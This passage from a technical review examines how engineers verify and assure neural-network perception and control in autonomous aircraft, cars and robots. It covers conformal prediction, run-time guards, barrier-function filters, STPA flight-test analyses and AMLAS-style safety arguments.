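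Even without knowing the order of the conditions in advance, Watson and colleagues can calculate an upper limit on the risk. If the risk in each scenario is at most ε, whatever the light, the risk over *k* scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. This holds as long as the aircraft's likely positions at the end of each scenario allow the same limit to apply to the next, which a solver checks. For bright scenarios alone, ε can be as low as 1 per cent if the aircraft starts in a favourable state, and the limit for ten scenarios is just under 10 per cent. For any mixture of bright and dark, they use an ε of 30.6 per cent. The limit for ten scenarios is then 97 per cent, which is valid but too high to be of much use to an engineer.

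The method also works for conditions other than lighting. In a second example, a simulated model race car uses a laser scanner to find its position on the track. Its worst-case probability of failure is 33.8 per cent over four left turns and 6.9 per cent over four right turns. A designer might therefore allow the car on clockwise circuits before anticlockwise ones.

Separate tables account only for the common causes of error that someone has named. Worn paint or a dirty lens could still produce a run of errors within the bright scenario, and the chain would treat those errors as independent. Each new condition also needs its own set of pictures for every state, so the data needed grows quickly when conditions combine.

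### Checking the model against a new environment

The airport where the system is used may also differ from the one where the engineers took their pictures. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* addresses this by combining a safety calculation with a test of whether the calculation's probabilities still apply.

The method gives each probability in the table a range instead of a single value. The model checker then uses the most dangerous values within these ranges to calculate the probability that the machine is safe. If there is, for example, 95 per cent confidence that the ranges contain the true probabilities, there is at least the same confidence that the machine is safe with at least the calculated probability.

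Engineers then collect data in the new environment. For each state, they treat every possible set of error rates as equally likely at first, then update these probabilities with the new data. They calculate the updated probability that the error rates fall within the old ranges, which gives their confidence that the old model still fits. If it is high, the safety calculation carries over to the new environment with that confidence, but if it is near zero, they need a new model.

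In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a target while its estimate of the target's position was noisy. The model guaranteed success with a probability of at least 58 per cent. In four new sets of 1,000 runs under the original conditions, the robot always succeeded, so the guarantee was valid but very cautious. The confidence that the model still applied was between 65 and 78 per cent. In ten other environments with a constant error added to the position estimates, the success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent, and the confidence fell to zero.

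This is a clean separation, but the shifted cases were easy to recognise because the added error was at least 2.45 units, and the robot only had to come within 2 units of the target. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether the model still applied to them. Engineers would most need the test for those smaller shifts, since a slightly different airport is more likely than a drastically different one.

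The reported confidence is also the median over all states. The researchers chose the median because the lowest value depended too much on states with little data. But the model could be wrong for almost half the states without affecting the median much. For the taxiing aircraft, these might include states near the edge of the taxiway, where a well-controlled aircraft rarely goes and engineers would therefore have few pictures.

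In the same experiments, the guaranteed probability of success depended heavily on the size of the states. It was only 3.6 per cent with square states 1 unit wide, but 99.98 per cent with states half a unit wide, for the same robot and task. The model has to allow for the robot being anywhere within a state, so large states include many dangerous movements that the real robot would not make.

Coarse states make the result of this model more cautious, but they can make the result of the taxiing chain either too cautious or not cautious enough, because the chain assumes that the network makes the same errors everywhere within a state. The chain gives an aircraft pointing 12 degrees off the line the same chance of a misreading, and of exceeding the limit at the next turn, as one pointing 34 degrees off. Smaller states would help, but they need more pictures in total and make the model slower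 to check.

### Sets of estimates instead of single estimates

The methods so far measure how often the network is wrong, but the controller still receives a single estimate, with no indication of when it is unreliable. Conformal prediction replaces this estimate with a set of possible states that contains the true state with a probability the engineers choose in advance.

To do this, engineers keep some pictures out of training and record the probability that the network assigns to the true state in each one. They then find a threshold that about 95 per cent of these probabilities exceed. In operation, the software lists every state whose probability is above the threshold. The list may have one state for a clear picture and several for a confusing one. If new pictures come from the same source as the ones kept out of training, the list contains the true state at least 95 per cent of the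 time, however good or bad the network is, although a bad network produces longer lists.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* applied this to a simulated wheeled robot, standing in for an aircraft, that follows a taxiway line. The researchers took 5,500 pictures with the robot at random positions and set aside 15 per cent of them to find the threshold. They combined the lists of states with a shield, a run-time guard that allows a command only if it is safe enough in every state on the list. They tried coverage levels of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent and calculated the results for up to 30 steps.

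Higher coverage made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But it also made the lists longer, and for many long lists no command was safe in every state, so the robot got stuck. At 95 per cent coverage, the robot sometimes completed more runs than with a shield that trusted a single estimate. At the two higher levels it completed fewer, because it got stuck so often. Some of the apparent safety gain at these levels therefore comes from the robot stopping before it could leave the taxiway.

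The coverage figure applies to one picture at a time, so it does not measure the safety of a whole run. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 30 lists in a run contain the true state would be about 21 per cent at 95 per cent coverage, and 86 per cent at 99.5 per cent. A list that omits the true state does not necessarily cause an accident.

The coverage figure is also an average over all pictures. If nine pictures in ten are bright, a network with 99 per cent coverage in bright light and 59 per cent in the dark still reaches 95 per cent overall. Engineers could set a separate threshold for each kind of light, as Watson and colleagues did with their tables, but they would again have to know which conditions matter.

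The guarantee also has a gap in a closed loop, because the researchers set the threshold using pictures from random positions, and a robot with a shield does not visit positions at random. They suggest running the robot with the shield, collecting new pictures, setting a new threshold and repeating, but they have not yet tested this. They have proved a limit on the risk over a whole run only for a robot with perfect perception that never gets stuck. They also leave open what a robot should do when the shield allows no command, such as stop, take another picture or call a human operator.

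## Run-time guards that limit a learned controller

The shield that limits the taxiing robot's commands is one kind of run-time guard, a separate mechanism that checks a learned component during operation and blocks, changes or replaces its output. Guards are attractive because they seem to avoid the hardest part of the safety argument. If engineers cannot verify a neural network that steers an aircraft, they can put a small conventional program between the network and the controls and verify that program. The argument has four premises:

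1. The guard has correct information about everything in the machine's state and surroundings that matters for safety.
2. The guard's limits cover every hazard.
3. In every state that the guard lets the machine enter, at least one safe action remains.
4. The guard acts in time.

If all four premises are true, the machine stays safe whatever the network does, and the safety case needs no claim about the network. The logic is sound, and *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of it for self-driving cars in a few lines, by checking each kind of command the guard can let through. It is much harder to show that the premises hold for a real machine.

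### Switching to a simpler controller

The best-known guard is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and update controllers while a system was running.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) describes the three parts of the Simplex architecture. The advanced controller, here a neural network, performs well but is unverified. The baseline controller is simple and verified. The decision manager monitors the machine's state and transfers control to the baseline controller when the network is about to make the machine unsafe. Engineers only have to verify the baseline controller and the decision manager.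 *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the baseline controller does not have to do the network's job. For a taxiing aircraft, it might only apply the brakes.

The switch is difficult to time. Ramakrishna and colleagues point out that a decision manager that always chose the baseline controller would be safe but would make the network useless. The switch has to come early enough for the baseline controller to recover, but late enough for the network to be useful.

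A sudden switch between controllers can also do harm, as when a pacemaker jumps from 65 to 120 beats per minute and makes the patient dizzy. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore blend the two controllers' commands, with weights that a learning algorithm adjusts. With blending, their small model car left its track 60 per cent less often than with the network alone. They recommend blending only where a machine may occasionally exceed its limits. Blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into the post.

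*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a switching guard that Collins Aerospace built for the taxiing aircraft. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's position without using the network. One adds up velocities from satellite navigation, another finds the centre line with conventional image processing, and the last adds up measured accelerations. The guard uses the estimate with the highest confidence to predict whether the aircraft will stay on the pavement, and then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. The slow setting gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. For a demonstration in the afternoon, Collins deliberately used a network trained only on morning pictures, and the guard intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

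The three monitors are not fully independent, because the software uses the image-processing estimate to reset the satellite position and starts the acceleration-based estimate from the better of those two. If the image processing mistook the edge of a shadow for the centre line, all three estimates could contain the same error. Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

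### Choosing the closest safe command

A filtering guard changes the network's command as little as possible instead of replacing it with a standard manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues give the usual form. If *w* is the command that the network wants and *x* is the state of the machine, the guard sends the command *u* that solves this problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *w*‖², subject to *B*(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0 for every barrier constraint *B*

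If *w* already satisfies every constraint, the guard sends it unchanged. Each barrier constraint belongs to a safety margin *h*(*x*), which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The constraint is

*B*(*x*, *u*) = (rate of change of *h* under the command *u*) + α(*h*) ≥ 0

where α is a function that grows with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but it may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. This makes the set of states with non-negative margins an invariant set, provided that a command satisfying the constraints always exists.

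Suppose a robot has to stay at least 2 metres from a wall. At a distance of *d* metres, its margin is *d* − 2, and driving towards the wall at speed *v* reduces the margin by *v* metres per second. If α is 0.5 per second times the margin, the constraint becomes

*v* ≤ 0.5 × (*d* − 2)

At 10 metres the limit is 4 m/s, so the guard allows a network command of 3 m/s but reduces one of 7 m/s to 4 m/s. The limit falls to 1 m/s at 4 metres and to zero at 2 metres, so the robot slows down smoothly and never crosses the margin.

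This rule assumes that the robot can slow down as fast as the limit falls. A robot that drives exactly at the limit has to lose half its speed per second, so it must brake at 2 m/s² when going 4 m/s and at 10 m/s² when going 20 m/s, which is more than most cars can do. If a robot can brake at no more than 6 m/s², the rule is valid only up to 12 m/s. For faster machines, the margin has to depend on speed as well as distance, so that it reaches zero while the machine can still stop.

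### When the guard relies on learned perception

The robot's guard also needs the distance to the wall as an input. Suppose the true distance is 10 metres, but learned perception reports 14. The guard then permits 0.5 × (14 − 2) = 6 m/s when the correct limit is 4 m/s. If the reports stay 4 metres too long and the robot drives at the permitted speed, it crosses the 2-metre margin after about 2.2 seconds and hits the wall at 1 m/s after about 3.6 seconds. The guard's software has no fault, and its proof is still correct for a guard that receives the true distance. But the guard was supposed to remove the need for claims about learned components, and here an error in learned perception causes the collision through the guard's input.

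*ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes the general problem: barrier constraints are defined for the true state, but a controller with learned perception has only an estimate of it. Engineers can make the guard subtract the largest possible error from each reported distance. If perception never overestimates by more than 4 metres, the guard can treat a reported 14 metres as 10 and permit 4 m/s. But it will also treat a correct report of 10 metres as 6, which halves the permitted speed to 2 m/s, and it will stop 6 metres from the wall a robot whose perception is accurate. The safety case also needs evidence for the 4-metre bound, which is a simple perception contract.

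Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, measured how such errors affect a filter. They tested a four-legged robot that estimated its position from its own movements and underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18 per cent. They also shifted its estimate 15 centimetres to one side. With an ordinary barrier filter, the robot entered the forbidden zone around an obstacle in 3 of 10 trials. In 1,000 simulated flights of a small drone, the ordinary filter let 0.1 per cent become unsafe at one error bound and 17.7 per cent at three times that bound. These position errors did not come from a neural network, but they affect a filter in the same way.

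A more cautious filter in the drone test accepted only commands that were safe for every position the drone might be in. It prevented all unsafe flights, but 2 to 3 per cent of flights ran out of time. In a simpler test, the same kind of filter had trouble choosing which side of the obstacle to pass. Rober and colleagues' own filter had no unsafe flights or timeouts in the drone test, and the robot completed all ten trials safely. However, it sets the amount of extra caution with a neural network that has no formal guarantee, so the guard now contains a learned component that someone has to assure.

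Guards for cars often take their information from the network they are guarding. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter with five rules, covering obstacles, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and fast turns. The filter uses the driving network's own object detections, map of the scene and planned path. The obstacle rule brakes only for objects close to the planned path, and it checks a narrower corridor when that path seems to go around something. A bad plan could therefore make the guard miss a real obstacle. Radar provides some protection. In one test, the network treated a painted wall as open road, and the guard caught the error because the radar detected something solid.

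Bansal and colleagues try to determine when a guard may use learned information. Their guard finds obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm that is guaranteed to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. They let the guard use learned lane boundaries because the network's lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's outputs. The guard may not use anything that the learned obstacle detection depends on, because a single fault could then disable both obstacle detectors.

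This rule is sensible but does not rule out common-cause failures. In Bansal and colleagues' test car, one network produces both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections from the same sensors, so glare might corrupt both. They reply that wrong lane boundaries are dangerous whether or not the guard uses them. That is true, but a lane error does not always cause an accident, and it becomes more dangerous if it also stops the guard from braking.

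Bansal and colleagues' formulas give an estimate of the difference. Suppose that without a guard, a lane error causes an accident 10 per cent of the time and a missed obstacle does so 90 per cent of the time, and that a lane error misleads the guard half the time. When both errors occur, the chance of an accident is 10 per cent if the guard ignores the lane boundaries and about 50 per cent if it uses them. Bansal and colleagues accept this extra risk because neither version of the guard guarantees safety when lane detection is wrong.

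### Two studies of aircraft flown by neural networks

Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to a planned flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft into formation behind another. A filter between the network and the controls prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside the permitted airspace. A second guard, the envelope monitor, checks quantities such as speed and angle of attack, and gives control to a safety pilot on board if any exceeds its limit. The pilot can also take over at any time.

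None of these protections covers every hazard. For example, the filter does not keep the aircraft out of the leading aircraft's jet wash or ensure that the pilot can see the leading aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues leave both hazards to the pilot's judgement and require the pilot to know that the filter does not protect against them. The safety case therefore has to rely on the filter, the monitor and the pilot together.

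In the control structure, the network, the filter, the envelope monitor and the pilot all receive the same position reports. If the leading aircraft reports a wrong position, the network may steer towards it and the filter may not intervene. The analysis therefore requires both aircraft to check that the reported values are plausible. The pilot can also look out of the window, since the test takes place only in daylight and good visibility.

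The analysis led to several requirements for the filter. Before each test, the crew's interface must check that the aircraft is far enough from the other aircraft and the airspace boundary, because the filter cannot preserve a safety margin that is missing at the start. The filter's own manoeuvres must not overload the aircraft or injure the pilot. If an error prevents the filter from correcting a command, the filter must send a fault signal that automatically gives control to the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues do not settle how much room the filter needs below the envelope monitor's limits to keep the monitor from repeatedly ending the test.

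*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) reports on the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet. In July 2023, the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron used it to flight-test agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. The flight computer limited the size of each command and disabled the agent if the aircraft exceeded speed or altitude bounds. The agent could also disable itself, and a remote pilot could disable it at any time.

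Before the flight, the team analysed the test with STPA and treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time". This is a good way to test a guard, because the guard argument promises safety for any output the network might produce. The team found three problems:

- The command limiters checked each command separately. They could not prevent unsafe combinations of commands, and because they kept no record of earlier commands, they could not prevent oscillations that grew over time.
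- The test team could not easily change the speed and altitude bounds at which the flight computer disabled the agent. To test this cut-off in flight, they would have had to fly the aircraft to its real limits.
- The remote pilot had no direct sign of whether the agent was in control or what it was doing. The display showed "autonomy mode", but the agent was not always flying when this mode was on.

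Separate limits on roll rate and load are not enough to keep an aircraft safe. An agent could roll the aircraft upside down at a permitted roll rate, then pull at a permitted load and dive towards the ground. A barrier constraint could prevent this if its margin took account of altitude, attitude and speed together, but someone has to think of that margin and have a good enough model of the aircraft to calculate it.

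Without the display, the pilot's process model can be wrong. A pilot who thinks the flight computer is holding the aircraft level may not react when the agent starts a turn. A pilot who thinks the agent is still flying may wait for it to correct a problem after it has been cut off. In either case the disable button works, but the pilot has no reason to press it. Bowers and Thomas recommend an unambiguous display of the agent's status.

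Another of their examples shows that even a clear display of who is in control may not be enough. An uncrewed aircraft is coming in to land with little fuel. Its software measures a large sideslip at altitude, infers that the crosswind at the landing site is too strong, and aborts the landing. The remote operator has a report that the wind on the ground is acceptable and receives no crosswind figure from the aircraft, so expects it to land and does not force it to. If the operator then requests another landing, the aircraft will abort again. To understand why, the operator needs to know the software's crosswind estimate as well as that the software is in control.

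Bowers and Thomas judge the XQ-58A's protections effective but imperfect. Because the design was already fixed, the team had to handle some of the problems through test procedures, and they recommend doing the analysis during design.

### When stopping is not safe

Many guards fall back on stopping the machine. This is easy to verify, and it often works on the ground, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. When the XQ-58A's agent is disabled, software automatically brings the roll and pitch to zero, holds the current speed and gives control to the remote pilot. That is safe only if the aircraft has enough height and the pilot is ready.

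Stopping is not always safe on the ground either. In *A microservice based control architecture for mobile robots in safety-critical applications*, Schrick, Hinckeldeyn and colleagues (2025) argue that emergency braking alone is not enough for robots in public spaces. A delivery robot that stops on a level crossing, for example, could be hit by a train.

When the network plans a route into the oncoming lane, no command satisfies all the rules and makes progress, so the guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built stops the car. The simulator counts this as a timeout, which is better than a collision, but on a real road a car stopped in the oncoming lane is in danger. The guard should have kept the car from entering the lane without a safe way out, but it checks commands only for the present scene. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot supply a safe route that the network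 never proposed.

Bansal and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that all obstacles stand still or move away, so braking early enough always avoids hitting what is ahead. They leave crossing traffic and pedestrians to future work, although these are a main reason for wanting a guard in a city. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which tests a filter for learned cruise control, gives emergency braking as an example of a fallback but warns that this does not imply that the fallback preserves safety.

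A fallback can also become unavailable when fuel, battery charge or time runs out. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that guards for driving mostly check for collisions and road boundaries, not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. Failing to complete a mission may be only an inconvenience for a car, but a series of individually safe detours could leave an aircraft with too little fuel to reach a runway.

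### Whether the guard acts in time

The calculation is usually fast. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* reports that the cruise-control filter and the learned controller together took about 2 milliseconds per step on average, measured on a general-purpose processor rather than a car's hardware. More cautious filters can take much longer. In the drone test by Rober and colleagues, the ordinary filter took 0.47 milliseconds per step, while the filter that checked every possible position took 45 milliseconds.

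Sensors and brakes often delay a guard's response more than its calculations do. In Bansal and colleagues' simulation, the laser scanner took two measurements a second, so a car travelling at 10 m/s would move 5 metres between them. Their guard guarantees a stop only below a maximum speed, which depends on how far away the guard can detect an obstacle.

The stopping distance also depends on the road. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested filters on a simulated race car whose learned driver crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter. At each step, a cautious filter let the car lose up to 8 per cent of its remaining safety margin, and a permissive one up to 55 per cent. With the tyre grip the filters assumed, the car did not crash with either filter. When the researchers reduced the grip by about 40 per cent without adjusting the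 filters, the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the permissive filter and in none with the cautious one.

The cautious filter was about a second slower per lap at normal grip, so Borquez and Fisac tried a third version, which became more cautious when the driver's sensor data looked unfamiliar. It did not crash at either level of grip and was slightly faster than the cautious filter. But the software could not detect low grip. The third version worked because the unfamiliar places on the track were sharp corners, which were also where low grip mattered most. On a familiar but icy corner, it might not become more cautious.

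### The cost of needless interventions

A cautious guard will sometimes intervene when the learned controller would have been safe. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues measured their guard's benefits and drawbacks by running the same driving network with and without it on 100 pairs of simulated routes. Both routes in a pair had the same hazard, but one had familiar objects and the other had unfamiliar ones.

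| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Clean completion, unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Clean completion, familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with driving below the minimum speed | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard roughly halved pedestrian collisions and helped most where the network was weakest. On a second benchmark, in situations the network knew well, clean completions fell from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent with the guard. The unguarded results for the paired routes come from a public leaderboard rather than the researchers' own runs, so small differences, such as the one on familiar routes, may not mean much.

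The guard that Bansal and colleagues tested had a more extreme drawback. When the network missed an obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the guard and in none with it. But when the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the guard braked so often that the car completed only one run in ten. With the learned lane boundaries, it completed seven in ten. In a separate simulation, the guard reported the missed obstacle to the planning software before the guard had to brake, and the car drove around the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

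Fear of needless interventions can also lead people to weaken a guard, as with Uber's one-second delay before braking. Designers therefore need to know which interventions were necessary, which is difficult to judge from the intervention alone. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) examines a simulated case in which software briefly corrected a car's driving three times, and replays the scene with one correction removed at a time. The car crashed when either the first or the second correction was removed, but when the third was removed it only passed closer to the other vehicle.

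Robots that work with people have a similar conflict between safety and usefulness. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, simulated three partners carrying a load through gates and corridors. A barrier filter reduced the time steps with a collision from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, but it also lowered the success rate from 67.3 to 59.3 per cent. Training the controllers to propose commands that needed less correction then raised the success rate to 71.0 per cent and reduced the time steps with a collision to 0.5 per thousand. When one of the partners is a person, the filter treats the person's movement as given and adjusts only the robots, so the group's safety still depends on what the person does.

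Other work on such robots combines several kinds of protection. In *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration*, Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) start from a list of risk factors for a learned controller, choose a countermeasure for each, and report that the measures were effective in simulation. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* calls the result an "AI Safety Envelope", a set of measures that protect, monitor and check the learned function.

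The SAGE results also suggest that the quality of a learned controller still matters when it has a guard. If the controller needs fewer corrections, an imperfect guard, such as the taxiway guard that failed once in a thousand demands, has fewer chances to fail. Unless all four premises hold without exception, the safety case still needs a claim about how often, and in which conditions, the learned controller will need the guard.

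## Arguing from the learned component to the safety of the whole

Engineers who need to show that the taxiing network is safe enough, with or without a guard, usually rely on an argument like this one:

1. The safety team knows the hazards of taxiing, including the one to which the network can contribute, leaving the taxiway.
2. If the network meets a stated requirement, it does not contribute to that hazard.
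3. Tests show that the network meets the requirement.
4. The test pictures represent what the camera will see in operation.
5. The camera, the steering controller, the brakes and the crew behave as the argument assumes.

The conclusion is that the network's contribution to the hazard is acceptable.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a strict way to check such arguments. Each step should be deductive, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. If a step is not deductive, engineers either add the missing premise and find evidence for it, or openly record the gap. They then look for "defeaters", reasons to doubt a premise or a step, as systematically as they look for hazards.

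By this standard, the argument for the aircraft has a gap. Tests on a sample of pictures can show at best that the network rarely violates the requirement, so the conclusion follows only if someone has also decided what rate of violations is acceptable.

### Objections to the five premises

Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete. A list written for aircraft taxied by pilots may omit hazards that automation introduces, such as a false alarm that stops the aircraft on an active runway. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. The developers discovered only after deployment that it could classify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue.

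They then went back to the hazard analysis, which is also the best reply to the objection. The premise need only be that a competent team has searched for hazards systematically and will search again when experience in service warrants it. The conclusion then covers only the hazards the team has listed.

The premise about the requirement fails if the network can meet the requirement and still steer the aircraft off the pavement. This could happen if the airport has painted a new centre line and the network accurately measures the distance to the old one. To address this, engineers can derive the limit from the aircraft's position on the pavement, as in a perception contract, and add a premise that the line in the picture is the current one. Someone at the airport then has to provide evidence for that premise.

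The objection to the test results is about quantity. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Engineers therefore need about 300,000 taxi runs without an excursion to claim a rate of at most one in 100,000. An aircraft that taxied 20 times a day would take 41 years to complete them. If one excursion occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need about 470,000 runs in total. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) cites estimates for self-driving cars that range from hundreds of millions to tens of billions of test miles.

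Pictures from the same run are not independent trials, so counting them separately overstates the evidence for such numbers. At ten pictures a second, a five-minute run produces 3,000 pictures, which would support a failure rate below one in a thousand if they were independent and all successful. But they share the same aircraft, light and paint, so they are closer to one trial than to 3,000. A single successful trial is almost no evidence, since the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95 per cent on the failure rate.

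Testing the network has to support only part of the claim if the aircraft also has an independent guard. If the guard fails once in a thousand demands, the aircraft can meet the target of one excursion in 100,000 runs even if the network needs the guard once in a hundred runs. About 300 runs without a demand on the guard would be enough to support that rate for the network. This reduction in testing depends on the guard's independence, because the calculation would be invalid if the same shadow could make both the network and the guard fail.

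Even a large number of tests may be weak evidence if the pictures do not represent operation. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

Suppose engineers claim that the network meets its requirement in every light in which the aircraft will taxi, and their evidence is that it passed a test on bright pictures. A good network might have a 95 per cent chance of passing, but a network that is poor only in the dark would pass just as often, so the measure is zero. If the engineers add dark pictures, and the poor network's chance of passing falls to 10 per cent while the good network's stays at 95, the measure rises to (0.95 − 0.10)/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.81.

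Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements to numbers here, and the exact values matter little. The exercise is useful because engineers have to imagine a specific bad network and ask whether their test would catch it. They can also restrict the operating domain to the conditions they tested, but neither measure helps with a condition that nobody has imagined.

The premise about the other parts often holds on the day of the test but no longer holds a year later, because someone has retuned the steering, fitted a different camera or changed the crew's duties. The usual answer is to write down each assumption, check it after every change and repeat the affected tests. This works reasonably well for equipment. It is much harder for assumptions about people, such as "the operator will notice and stop the aircraft", the kind that failed in Tempe.

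### How AMLAS builds the argument

The best-developed method for constructing such an argument is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, from the University of York. It has six stages, which follow the development of a learned component. For each stage, AMLAS provides an argument pattern, a diagram of claims and evidence with blanks that the engineers fill in. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car:

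| Stage | Main claim | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it | Detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| Requirements | Measurable requirements for the network capture those safety requirements | A detection score of at least 0.90, also in rain, fog and glare |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs that UK roads do not have, and add synthetic pictures of heavy rain |
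| Learning | The developers chose a suitable network and training process | Choose the network with the best trade-off between missed and false signs |
| Verification | The network meets its requirements on data that its developers did not use | Increase the fog until the score falls below 0.90 |
| Deployment | The network still meets its requirements in the actual machine | Repeat the tests after compressing the network for the car's computer |

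Most of the standard argument is in this table. The data stage supports the premise that the test pictures represent operation, the verification stage supports the premise about test results, and the deployment stage covers the other parts of the machine. But the scoping pattern includes an explicit assumption that the system safety process has correctly identified the requirements allocated to the component. Engineers who use AMLAS therefore take the hazards, and the component's part in them, as given. For the taxiing aircraft, they would start from a position-error limit that someone else had derived.

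Paterson and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining AMLAS with guidance for the whole system. They also list what the derivation for stop signs would have to consider, including how many signs a careful human driver misses, how many the car will meet, how many frames it gets of each and how far it needs to brake. They do not show how to calculate the figure of 95 per cent of frames from these.

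The missing calculation matters because the 95 per cent requirement does not ensure that the car stops. At 50 km/h, the car covers the last 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds, during which its camera takes about 58 frames at ten per second. If the network misses 5 per cent of these frames at random, the car will almost always detect the sign. But a network that detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never detects the other one also reaches 95 per cent, and the car would then drive through one stop sign in 20. The limit on false detections, less than 1 per cent of frames, would allow almost one false stop sign every ten seconds. It would be much better to set the requirements per sign than per frame.

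The requirements stage creates another gap because the engineers replace three safety requirements (on missed signs, false signs and the position of each sign) with one score, the mean average precision. This score combines all three kinds of error, so a network that misses more signs can keep the same score by reporting fewer false ones. Paterson and colleagues require engineers to show that the chosen score still implies each original requirement, and they list how to define precise safety metrics as an open question.

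Independent researchers have applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians. Hawkins, one of its developers, and others have applied it to a wildfire alert system, where the hazards were missed fires and false alarms. Paterson and colleagues connect the deployment stage with work by Denney and Pai on a taxiing aircraft. In that work, software monitors the safety argument's assumptions during operation and triggers a recovery if they no longer hold. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning for perception and prediction, and needs further work for components that learn by trial and reward.

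### Arguing from hazardous outputs

Smith and colleagues propose argument patterns that begin with the ways a component's output can contribute to a hazard, a subject AMLAS leaves to others. Each of their four contribution modes has its own pattern, which engineers fill in separately for every hazard.

The one pattern described in detail covers output that is expected and accurate but still hazardous. To support the claim, engineers show that each output is either harmless when accurate or masked by another mechanism when it exceeds the safety threshold. They also show that the developers have dealt with each known cause, such as dangerous conditions left out of the training data. If the engineers can do this for all four modes, they conclude that the component's overall contribution is under control.

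Going through the outputs is difficult because engineers have to consider each output together with the true state. For example, the taxiing network's output "one metre right of the line" is neither safe nor hazardous until someone specifies where the aircraft really is. The masking option also assumes that the machine can detect when an output exceeds the threshold. With the old centre line, the network's estimates would look normal, and only a separate source of position, such as satellite navigation, could reveal the problem. This part of the argument therefore depends on a run-time guard.

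AMLAS gives engineers far more guidance on data, training and tests, while the patterns from Smith and colleagues are more clearly linked to hazards. The two complement each other well, because an accurate output that contributes to a hazard is direct evidence against the assumption that the allocated requirement was right.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and components rated as harmless

Carmakers have to make the argument fit several overlapping standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse and functions that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 complements both with guidance on AI in road vehicles. Paterson and colleagues list it among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported.

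In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm describe how a learned component can be left out of such arguments. Under ISO 26262, analysts rate each hazardous malfunction by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it. High ratings bring strict safety requirements, while the lowest, QM (quality management), brings none. The researchers say developers often wrongly conclude that a component rated QM cannot affect safety.

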